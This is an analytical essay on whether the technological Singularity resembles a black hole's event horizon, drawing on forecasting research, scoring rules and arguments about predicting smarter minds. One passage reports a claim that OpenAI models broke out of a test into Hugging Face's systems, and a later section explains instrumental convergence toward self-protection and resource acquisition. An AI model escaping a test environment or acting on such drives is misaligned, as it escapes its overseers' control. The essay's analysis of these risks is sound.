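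In Bostrom's comparison, the traveller crosses the horizon without noticing. This requires a large black hole, and so presumably a large, slow transition, closer to what Vinge called a soft takeoff. People would notice a hard takeoff, which is the case Vinge's own essay mostly describes. He expected an intellectual runaway faster than any technical revolution so far, with the posthuman era perhaps a month or two away, or a day or two. People who say that we have crossed although ordinary life goes on are therefore relying on an unnoticed crossing, which was not part of Vinge's idea. Brand, by contrast, compared the strain that people already felt from the pace of events to the stretching of a traveller "like taffy", and he thought the result might be a kind of dismemberment of society.

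### The horizon's position depends on the future

An event horizon is, by its exact definition, the boundary of the region from which light will never escape to a great distance. Knowing where the boundary is now therefore requires knowing everything that will happen later.

For example, a person could be floating in empty space at the centre of a huge, thin sphere of light that is rushing inwards from all sides, with as much energy as is contained in the mass of 4 million Suns. They would feel nothing, because the shell's own gravity cancels out inside it, and they would not see it coming, because no signal can travel faster than light.

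The horizon for this mass has a radius of 12 million km, which light takes about 40 seconds to cover. Suppose the person sends out flashes of light from the centre. A flash escapes only if it meets the incoming shell while the shell's radius is still more than 12 million km. The borderline flash meets the shell at exactly 12 million km, so it left the centre about 40 seconds earlier, when the shell was still 24 million km away.

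The path of that dividing flash is the event horizon. It begins as a point at the centre, in empty space, and grows outwards at the speed of light until it meets the shell. The person is inside it about 80 seconds before the shell arrives, and no instrument they could carry would detect the change. If a sphere of mirrors turned the shell back just before it shrank to 12 million km, no black hole would form. There would never have been a horizon, and the person would never have been trapped, even though their instruments would have given the same readings up to the 40-second mark.

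Hardly any writers on the Singularity borrow this property, but it carries over better than the others. Whether people have passed a point of no return depends on what they and their machines do afterwards. "We are past the event horizon" is therefore a forecast that nothing will reverse the process, even though it is worded as a report on the present.

In SciTechDaily's *New Theory Suggests We've Been Wrong About Black Holes for 60 Years*, the physicist Daryl Janzen argues that physicists have confused what is inevitable with what has happened, and that black holes may keep forming forever without ever being complete. This contradicts the standard account, in which a falling traveller crosses the horizon after a finite time by their own watch. His distinction is still a sound warning about claims that the Singularity has arrived, because showing that the process was unstoppable would not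 show that it was complete.

### Whether anyone could check a claim to have crossed

Even if a crossing can go unnoticed, the fact that ordinary life continues is not evidence that one has happened. Ordinary life is certain to continue if we have not crossed, and at most equally certain if we have. People who say "we are in the Singularity, and look how normal it feels" have therefore given no evidence that we are in the Singularity.

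The same retreat also protects the claim from its critics. Marcus points out that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly rehiring, and that the promised age of abundance has not come. This is good evidence against a Singularity that would transform the economy as it arrived, but not against one that nobody would notice. People who believe in the unnoticeable kind cannot cite dramatic events as evidence either. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which he took to mean that AI had already "slipped from our control". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's reply that the breach does not prove it. Their dispute makes sense only if crossing into the Singularity leaves evidence.

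In physics, though, people can check a crossing that nobody can feel. Astronomers work out the mass of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy by tracking the stars that orbit it. The mass gives the radius of the horizon, so a traveller who kept track of their distance could tell approximately when they had crossed. They would be relying on a theory that had passed many other tests. Researchers who simulate colliding black holes have a similar problem, because they can locate the true event horizon only after the simulation has run. While it is running, they track a substitute, a surface from which even light aimed outwards gets no farther out. On the usual assumptions about matter, such a surface always lies inside an event horizon.

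A claim about AI would likewise need a measurable quantity, a threshold value, and a tested theory that connects the threshold with the loss of control or foresight. Recursive self-improvement is the usual candidate for the quantity. Shivam calls it a threshold that people can in principle check, since a system either is doing it or is not. In practice the distinction is less clear, as Altman's 2025 essay described a "larval version", which implies degrees. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) found two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed on the answer.

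Bostrom also relied on detectable signs. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but thought they still couldn't keep learning from experience, so working with one was like having a brilliant recruit for whom it was "always their first day at the job". This is consistent with his black hole comparison, because a traveller can estimate their position without feeling the edge. But the traveller needs a theory to do that, and there is no equivalent theory for AI. Even a clear case of a machine improving its successor would not show that people had lost the ability to stop it or to foresee what it would do next.

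The claim that the process has passed a point of no return is easier to refute than to confirm. If governments or companies deliberately stopped the process and it stayed stopped, the claim would be false. If nobody ever stops it, that might be because nobody could, or only because nobody chose to.

### The traveller and the ordinary horizon

The most serious problem with the comparison is that humanity is in the position of the traveller who crosses the horizon. A distant observer loses sight of the traveller for good, but the traveller can still see their surroundings. If people live through the Singularity, they will observe the world after it day by day and be able to make new forecasts from there, even if they understand little of what they see. Those forecasts might be poor, but that would depend on people's abilities and the world they were in, not on the boundary they had crossed.

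According to *The event horizon is near*, an observer who falls in always sees the event horizon further down. This is roughly right as a description of the view, since the dark disc of the black hole stays ahead of the observer even after the crossing. The ordinary horizon also stays ahead of a traveller. For someone whose eyes are 1.7 metres above the sea, it is about 4.7 km away, and if they sail 4.7 km towards it, it is still 4.7 km ahead. From a cliff 100 metres high, it is about 36 km away. This kind of horizon depends on where the observer is, so observers never cross their own.

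If the singularity is understood as a limit of prediction, an ordinary horizon may be a better comparison than an event horizon. Suppose that forecasters in 2025 could see twenty years ahead. If the limit is fixed at 2045, forecasters in 2035 will see only ten years ahead, and those in 2044 only one. If it moves like an ordinary horizon, forecasters in 2035 will again see about twenty years ahead, to 2055. Better methods would extend the view, as standing on a cliff does.

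The distance people can see ahead could also shrink without there being any wall. Brand observed in 1999 that people had begun to speak of the near future in months instead of years, and of the distant future in years instead of decades. This is more like fog closing in on a ship, which gives sailors a reason to slow down, than like a ship nearing an edge. Brand worried, however, that treating everything beyond a certain date as unknowable makes haste seem a virtue and lets recklessness pass for decisive action.

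Fog and a wall could be hard to tell apart for a while, because in both cases forecasters see less far ahead each year. But a wall would stop all forecasts at about the same calendar date, whatever their subject, while the limit in fog would vary by subject and could lift again. Telling them apart therefore requires measuring how far ahead particular forecasters can see on particular questions, and repeating the measurement over the years.

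## How a limit of prediction can be defined and measured

The claim that the world after the Singularity is unpredictable is too vague to test. A testable version must specify who is predicting, what tools they have, what quantity they are predicting, how far ahead, and what simpler method they have to beat. For example, one could claim that professional forecasters, using public data and the AI systems of 2026, cannot predict American unemployment eight years ahead any better than someone who assumes the rate will stay the same. That may well be false, and researchers could find out by comparing the forecasts with the actual rate eight years later.

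The predictive horizon is the lead time beyond which a given forecaster's predictions of a given quantity are no more accurate than a baseline. A baseline is a simpler method, such as using the historical frequency of similar events or assuming that nothing will change. It is the most important part of the definition because some distant predictions are easy to get right. A forecaster who predicts that Iceland will have no nuclear weapons in 2060 will probably be right, but shows no skill, because assuming that nothing will change gives the same answer.

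Few old predictions are precise enough to score in this way. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most arguments about forecasts of ten years or more are anecdotal, with optimists listing a few predictions that came true and pessimists listing a few that failed badly. Open Philanthropy also points out that even a precise forecast can't be checked if nobody still measures the variable reliably when the date arrives. Vinge's claim that our models will fail is harder still to score, because he did not say which models or what they would fail to predict.

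### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (f − x)². Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Exaggerating makes the average score worse. If events have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster will average 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

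Skill compares the forecaster's average score B with the baseline's average score B₀:

skill = 1 − B/B₀

Suppose events of some kind have happened 25% of the time in the past, and this rate is the baseline. A forecaster gives probabilities for four possible events of this kind, first ten years ahead and again one year ahead. Only event A happens.

| Event | Happened? | Baseline | Forecast one year ahead | Forecast ten years ahead |
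|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| B | no | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| C | no | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| D | no | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.188 | 0.098 | 0.195 |
| Skill | | 0 | 48% | −4% |

The forecaster's error is about half the baseline's at one year and slightly larger than the baseline's at ten years, so the predictive horizon is somewhere between one and ten years. A real test would need far more than four questions, because with so few, one lucky guess would change the result.

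### A fixed date and a shrinking lead time

If nothing beyond a fixed date could be predicted, the predictive horizon (how many years ahead people can predict) would shorten by exactly one year every year. If prediction became harder without a fixed limit, the horizon could shorten more slowly or more quickly. Suppose it falls by a fifth every five years, from 20 years in 2025 to 16 in 2030 and about 13 in 2035. The last predictable year still moves forward, from 2045 to 2046 and then to 2048. If the horizon fell to 12 years by 2030 instead, the last predictable year would move back to 2042. This would be more alarming than a fixed limit because people would lose the ability to predict events in years they could once foresee.

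Researchers will not know until 2045 whether twenty-year forecasts made in 2025 had any skill, so they would discover a shrinking prediction horizon late. Short forecasts give quicker results. If nothing after 2045 could be predicted, even three-year forecasts made in 2043 would fail on every subject, but researchers could not score them until 2046, too late for the warning to be useful.

### The limit in weather forecasting

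Meteorologists have a formula for a limit of this kind. The atmosphere amplifies small differences, so an error in measuring today's weather grows. If the error starts at δ and grows at the rate λ, after a time t it is δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, such as the typical difference between two random days in the same season. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ gives the time T at which this happens:

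T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The relation is approximate because errors grow more slowly as they become large. If errors double every two days, the growth rate λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a day. An error that starts at 1/32 of the size that makes a forecast useless needs five doublings, or ten days, to reach that size. Instruments ten times as accurate would add (ln 10)/λ, or about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement would add the same amount, so instruments a million times as accurate would add only about 40 days.

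In this formula, any date can in principle be forecast, but each extra week requires measurements about ten times as accurate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere may be harder to predict, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms. Each improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, the total gain would never exceed ten days however good the instruments became. That would be a strict limit for both machines and people.

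Technology has no agreed λ. Meteorologists can estimate λ by running a model of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting points and measuring how quickly the runs separate. Nobody has comparable equations for technology or can run history twice. It is also unclear which variables to measure. A list drawn up in 1980 would not have included large language models, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. Small causes probably have large effects in the history of technology, but without a value for λ, nobody can calculate how many years ahead technology is predictable.

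### How far ahead people have seen

Without a formula, we can look at how people's forecasts have turned out. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test between 1984 and 2003, with 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, who made roughly 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. Most of the questions covered the next one to five years. According to an online summary, *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts, who typically had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience in their field, beat Berkeley undergraduates but barely did better than someone who gave each possible outcome an equal chance of 33%.

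*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers of the earlier study often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. That study did not show that the experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and it had no data on whether anyone could forecast more than five years ahead.

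Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The table gives the average Brier scores.

| Subject | Years ahead | Baseline: actual frequency | Baseline: no change | Non-experts | Experts |
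|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts had a skill of about 50% against the actual frequency, and the non-experts about 20%. This baseline was hard to beat because the researchers calculated it afterwards from what had happened. The experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. On borders, both groups had a skill of only about 12% at 25 years, and expertise made no difference. The forecasters could therefore predict at least 25 years ahead on nuclear weapons, but had little skill on borders at that range.

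The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The successful nuclear forecasts all concern India, Pakistan and North Korea, and only four of the thirteen forecasters in 1988 were experts on the subject. Most participants answered the nuclear questions in about an hour, on a scale with no value between zero and 10%, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues accept that sceptics can attribute the result to easy questions in a calm period of history.

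The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. The proliferation experts gave an average of 5% and the others 13%, so the experts scored better when no war occurred. If a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Forecasters earn good records in quiet times partly by giving little weight to sudden breaks with the past, and the Singularity would be a very large break. A good record on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor guide to whose Singularity forecast to trust.

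The horizon also depends on the forecaster. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. Looking 300 days ahead, they could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. The superforecasters also worked together in elite teams, so individual ability may not explain all of this fivefold difference.

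### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts of when AI would reach the human level have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date. The experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from those of past predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, but the most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was that it was 15 to 25 years away. If people say AI is the same number of years away in 1960 and in 2010, their answer contains almost no information about when it will arrive.

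Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on mathematics tests. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best AI system then scored about 7%. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025, but the best system reached 50% in June 2022. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

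These errors do not prove that forecasters had reached a limit. At a true limit, nobody could know in advance which way to correct a forecast. Here the forecasters underestimated progress on mathematics both times, and people can correct such a bias once they know about it. However, two errors do not establish a general bias, and forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive had mostly been too early.

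### Totals and particular events

People can often predict a total without being able to predict its parts, because independent errors in the parts cancel out. If 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of dying next year, an insurer can expect about 100 deaths, give or take 10 or so, but cannot say who will die. A forecaster who can't predict whether it will rain in London next 14 July still knows that July there will be warmer than January.

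Progress in AI might work in the same way. *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, reports that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, and it has usually fallen fairly smoothly as companies trained larger models. The newsletter also warns that AI will gain abilities that nobody considered in advance. In November 2026, for instance, an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis while working with Claude, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Nobody could have predicted the month of that announcement or the theorem involved from a perplexity curve, and the curve would not show whether the proof is correct.

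But totals aren't always smooth either. A score on MATH is a total over many problems, and the 2021 forecasts of it were far off. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI bots with its professional forecasters since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score in each contest. Zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals won.

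| Contest | Score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Anyone who extrapolated from the first four results would have expected the bots to fall further behind the professionals, but they had almost caught up by the next contest. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) used a separate series, which runs the major models with a standard prompt, to project that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027. That projection may still be about right. It was possible to predict the general direction over two or three years, but not the timing.

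Totals also stay predictable only while the process behind them stays the same. Von Foerster's population curve failed because families became smaller. The Singularity, as Vinge described it, would change the process because minds other than ours would start to carry it out, so a smooth trend up to that point would be weak evidence about what followed.

### What disagreement shows

Forecasters in 2026 disagree widely about advanced AI, and some people take the disagreement as proof that its future is unknowable. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. A forecaster who works with an AI company and writes the newsletter Telling the Future thinks the chance is lower and says he does not know whether a singularity is near.

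When nobody has useful information but everyone accepts the same baseline, good forecasters agree. For example, they all give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. If one forecaster gives an event 10% and another gives it 90%, one of them will score 0.01 and the other 0.81, whatever happens. Their average is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would both have scored with 50%. Wide disagreement therefore means that some people are forecasting badly, but others may be forecasting well.

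The Singularity has no accepted baseline because nothing like it has happened before. Honest forecasters can start from very different assumptions and have no results to bring them together. One test is whether people with better records on shorter questions agree more about the long run. In the 1997 nuclear-war forecasts, proliferation experts gave an average probability of 40% for a war within a hundred years and the other forecasters gave 42%, with very wide differences within both groups. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that knowing who had forecast well over 25 years did not help narrow the range for 2097.

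That still does not prove that a limit exists. Even decades from now, researchers will have only one history to check forecasts against. They will never learn whether the true yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether it was a tiny fraction of that.

### When machines make the forecasts

All of this evidence concerns people working mostly without AI. If AI can predict further ahead, the limit may come from unaided human ability rather than from how predictable the future is.

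AI systems improved quickly as forecasters in 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from the institute's own test. The test generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and these suit machines that can look up a lot of data. It takes other questions from prediction platforms, and these often concern one-off events that call for judgement. On the platform questions, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

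"Parity" here means that the difference in accuracy between the system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large would turn up about four times in ten if the two were equally accurate. This does not establish that they are. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions, because it had last collected their predictions in 2024. It planned a new round for the autumn.

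Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, was not persuaded. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, and describes a case in which superforecasters barely changed theirs without a real signal from the Federal Reserve, and were right. This is a fair objection to questions taken from prediction markets, because an AI can score well on them by staying close to a price that other people have worked out. The company also noted that the professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin in every quarterly Metaculus contest, but the 2026 contests no longer support that.

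On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, among hundreds of entrants. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck strongly affects who wins. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written during the summer contest, called such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Its author had nevertheless come to think that machines were nearly as good as skilled people at forecasting.

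The comparison that Metaculus published on 1 December is stricter. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Wilson also ranked everyone individually, and four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten. By the end of 2026, the best bots and the best people were about equal, at least on questions like these.

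These questions cover only the near future. In the spring contest, Metaculus asked the bots about events that would be settled between January and May, so the longest lead time was under five months. We can't infer from equal performance at five months who would do better at ten years, or whether either would have any skill at that range.

It is also unclear how much forecasting can still improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, takes this as a sign that most of the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, in which case machines will level off near the best humans. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that sport is unusual because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain.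 The markets improved on a guess of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points in sport, while the professionals at Metaculus improve on it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Alexander puts the chance that machines will far surpass people at about 70%.

Alexander is right that irreducible uncertainty differs greatly from one question to another, so a single limit for all forecasts is unlikely. He also thinks that someone who fully understood both AI and economics could say almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, since the answer also depends on elections, laws and perhaps wars over more than twenty years.

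Questions about the Singularity are also harder than the ones machines have answered well, because they are conditional on the arrival of machines smarter than people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Researchers expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they still thought machines were behind the best superforecasters on such questions. A machine forecasting the Singularity would also have to predict the actions of other machines, some perhaps smarter than itself.

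Machines offer one new way to measure long horizons. Developers can give a system only the information that was available on some past date and ask it about events that have since happened, which is impossible with a person who remembers them. They now use this to improve forecasts over months. In principle, researchers could train a model only on text from 2000 or earlier, ask it about 2020, and measure a twenty-year horizon without waiting twenty years. They would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data, which is difficult even over short periods. The test could also cover only years in which no machine was smarter than people.

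## Whether a smarter mind can be predicted

A machine that tries to forecast the actions of a smarter machine has the same handicap as a person who tries it. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, both will fail. Written out in full, the argument for that claim has four premises:

1. After the Singularity, superhuman minds will drive events.
2. To know what a mind will do, a forecaster must be at least as smart as that mind.
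3. Humans will not be as smart as the minds that drive events.
4. Nobody can predict an event without predicting the actions that bring it about.

The conclusion of the argument is that humans will not be able to predict events after the Singularity. People who use this argument usually leave out the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because the second premise is about actions and the conclusion is about events.

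### Copying Deep Blue

Vinge first ran into the problem as a young writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, opens with his recollection of sending the editor John Campbell a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer can make a character quick at arithmetic or fluent in forty languages, but can't give the character a better idea than the writer can think of.

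The Arbital entry applies the second premise to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. So if you can't play that well, you can't predict all its moves. Deep Blue's programmers also had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a machine that played better than they did. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, this limit applies to people without machine aid. Someone with a second copy of a chess program could run it to find out what the first would do, though the prediction would then come from the copy.

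The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this reasoning into a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Suppose a person could predict every decision a superintelligence makes. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

The proof rules out very little. It allows for a forecaster who gets 999,999 of a machine's decisions right and one wrong, or one who foresees the result of every decision but none of the decisions themselves. Yampolskiy limits his claim to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and he accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. The proof also doesn't account for time. A good amateur who spent a month on each position might find many of the moves that a champion finds in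 three minutes. That would be no help during the game, but it means that a slower mind can sometimes work out what a faster one did.

The copying argument works well for chess because anyone who knows the right move can make it. Most predictions don't enable us to do what we predict. I can predict that an Olympic sprinter will run 100 metres in under eleven seconds, but I can't do it myself. Similarly, someone might correctly predict that a superintelligent machine will design a cheap fusion reactor without knowing how to design one. To copy the machine, they would have to predict the design in detail. The argument therefore shows only that we can't foresee a smarter mind's actions in enough detail to match them.

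Some situations are also too simple for superior intelligence to matter. Two competent adults will always draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them. *Vingean uncertainty* makes this exception for domains simple and closed enough that people already know the best play. Even in chess, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal.

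A mind can also be unpredictable without being smarter than ours. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that searches among options that people find hard to think about. Its strategies could surprise us even if it were less competent than us overall. Being surprised by a machine is therefore poor evidence that it has become smarter than us.

### Predicting the result of a game

Chess also provides a test of the fourth premise, because players have ratings. If one player is rated D points above another, the usual formula gives the stronger player's expected score in a game:

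E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−D/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

The next table converts these figures into forecasts and gives their Brier scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, it ignores draws and treats the expected score as the probability of winning. The baseline is a forecaster who gives each player a 50% chance of winning.

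| Rating lead | Expected score | Average Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.182 | 27% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 67% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 96% |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.6% |

As the gap in strength between two players widens, it gets easier to predict who will win, even for someone who doesn't know how the pieces move. Predicting the moves gets harder, because a stronger opponent's best move more often depends on something you haven't seen. When an opponent is only as strong as you are, you can guess many of the moves because you would have considered the same ones. The fourth premise is therefore false in chess.

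Yudkowsky has written for years about how an opponent's moves can be unpredictable even when the result is predictable. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), he observed that when he plays a stronger opponent, each move that surprises him makes him more confident that he will lose. A reader pointed out that surprising moves from an opponent who plays at random also make you more confident of the result, except that you expect to win. You therefore need other evidence of the opponent's strength to know which result a surprising move suggests.

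*Vingean uncertainty* makes a more exact comparison between Deep Blue and an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, you write down the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You therefore forecast the next move identically for both programs, but expect very different results from their games.

Suppose you know that Deep Blue sees more than you do, so in every position you give a total probability of 10% to moves that look like blunders to you. If your probabilities are accurate, Deep Blue will make about four such moves in a 40-move game. So will RandomBlue, a player that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Deep Blue's will be good moves whose point you missed, while RandomBlue's will mostly be real blunders. RandomBlue's chance of making none of these moves all game is 0.9^40,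 or about 1.5%.

This looks paradoxical, because anyone who could work through all the consequences would predict the result from their forecasts of the moves. People can't calculate that much, so they judge the result separately, from what they know about the player. This judgement contains information that their move-by-move forecasts lack.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but you can predict that it will end up at the airport. You can do this without a map, or even knowing where the journey started, as long as you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can drive well enough and knows the way.

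Some readers doubted that this was special to intelligence. One pointed out that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable place. Another replied that you can prove the ball will reach the bottom if you know the probability of each bounce, but to show that Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to win, not just the probability of each of his moves.

Another reader offers a better comparison, a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. A thermostat isn't intelligent, but it switches the heating on and off as needed to hold the temperature, so the temperature is easier to predict than the switching. This makes the chess result less mysterious and more general, since it should hold for any system that reliably adjusts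 its actions to reach a known target.

### When the goal is known, and when it isn't

A thermostat's dial shows its target temperature, and the rules of chess define winning. We can't look up a superintelligence's goal this way, and that is a much better reason to doubt our forecasts of its behavior than its greater intelligence.

Suppose you get into the car without knowing where the driver wants to go. A poor driver who doesn't know the city will probably still be nearby in an hour, but a skilled one who knows every road could be anywhere within fifty miles. Greater ability narrows the range of likely results when we know the agent's goal, but widens it when we don't, because a more capable agent can bring about more outcomes. So someone who has no idea what a superintelligence wants can accept everything in the rating table and still expect to be unable to predict the result.

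Knowing the goal wouldn't always be enough either. The first row of the table shows that the forecast has no skill when the players are evenly matched, even though both players' goals are clear. If several superintelligences had opposed goals and roughly equal abilities, we could know what each one wanted without knowing which would get it. Ratings also depend on earlier games, and the first superintelligence might have a long record in mathematics or programming but would have none in running a world economy.

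Predicting that Kasparov will win gives us almost no information about which of his pieces will survive, because he can win with many different final positions and will sacrifice a knight if that helps. People who ask about life after the Singularity mostly want to know what will happen to humans. Similarly, unless human welfare is part of the machine's goal, a correct forecast that the machine will succeed might not answer that question.

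Forecasters have three main ways to predict something about an agent whose goal they don't know. They can look for steps that would help with almost any goal, things no agent could do, and the kinds of agent most likely to survive competition.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change, and acquire resources. Bostrom later developed the idea under the name *instrumental convergence*. Whatever a machine's goal is, the machine will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running and has more energy, materials and computing power. *Vingean uncertainty* uses this idea to explain how we might recognise an alien machine as the work of intelligent beings. We could see that its superconducting cables were an efficient way to carry electricity without learning what the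 electricity was for.

Instrumental convergence is a forecast about tendencies rather than a law, and it depends on what the agent is like. A machine that plans far ahead to maximise something has a reason to gather resources without limit. One whose goal is to finish a small task and stop has much less reason to, and one that mostly imitates people might not plan in this way at all. The forecast is also vague about how far an agent would go. Still, it shows that we can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing anything about its goal.

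Physical limits allow narrower but much firmer forecasts. If nothing can travel faster than light, a machine switched on in 2045 can't affect a star 100 light years away before 2145, however clever it is. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaos also limits how well a superintelligence could predict systems such as the weather, because thinking harder doesn't remove measurement errors. But an agent that can't predict a system may still be able to control it, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without a weather forecast. Chaos is therefore more certain to limit a superintelligence's predictions than its actions.

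The economist Robin Hanson has put more weight on selection. If many agents compete, those that grow fastest will eventually make up most of the population. Suppose 1% of agents belong to a type that grows by 10% a year, and the other 99% to a type that grows by 5%. The faster type will be half of the total after about 99 years and 99% of it after 200. We can predict this without knowing what any of the agents want. In a 1998 paper on interstellar colonisation, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson used this kind of reasoning to work out how colonists at the frontier would behave, since those who travelled more slowly would have fallen behind it.

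Selection requires competition. If one superintelligence gained control of everything, or if all of them agreed to limit growth, the fastest-growing type might not win. Even if competition continues, we have to know which traits help an agent grow in the new conditions to predict the outcome, and that might be hard to work out beforehand.

### Vinge and his critics in 1998

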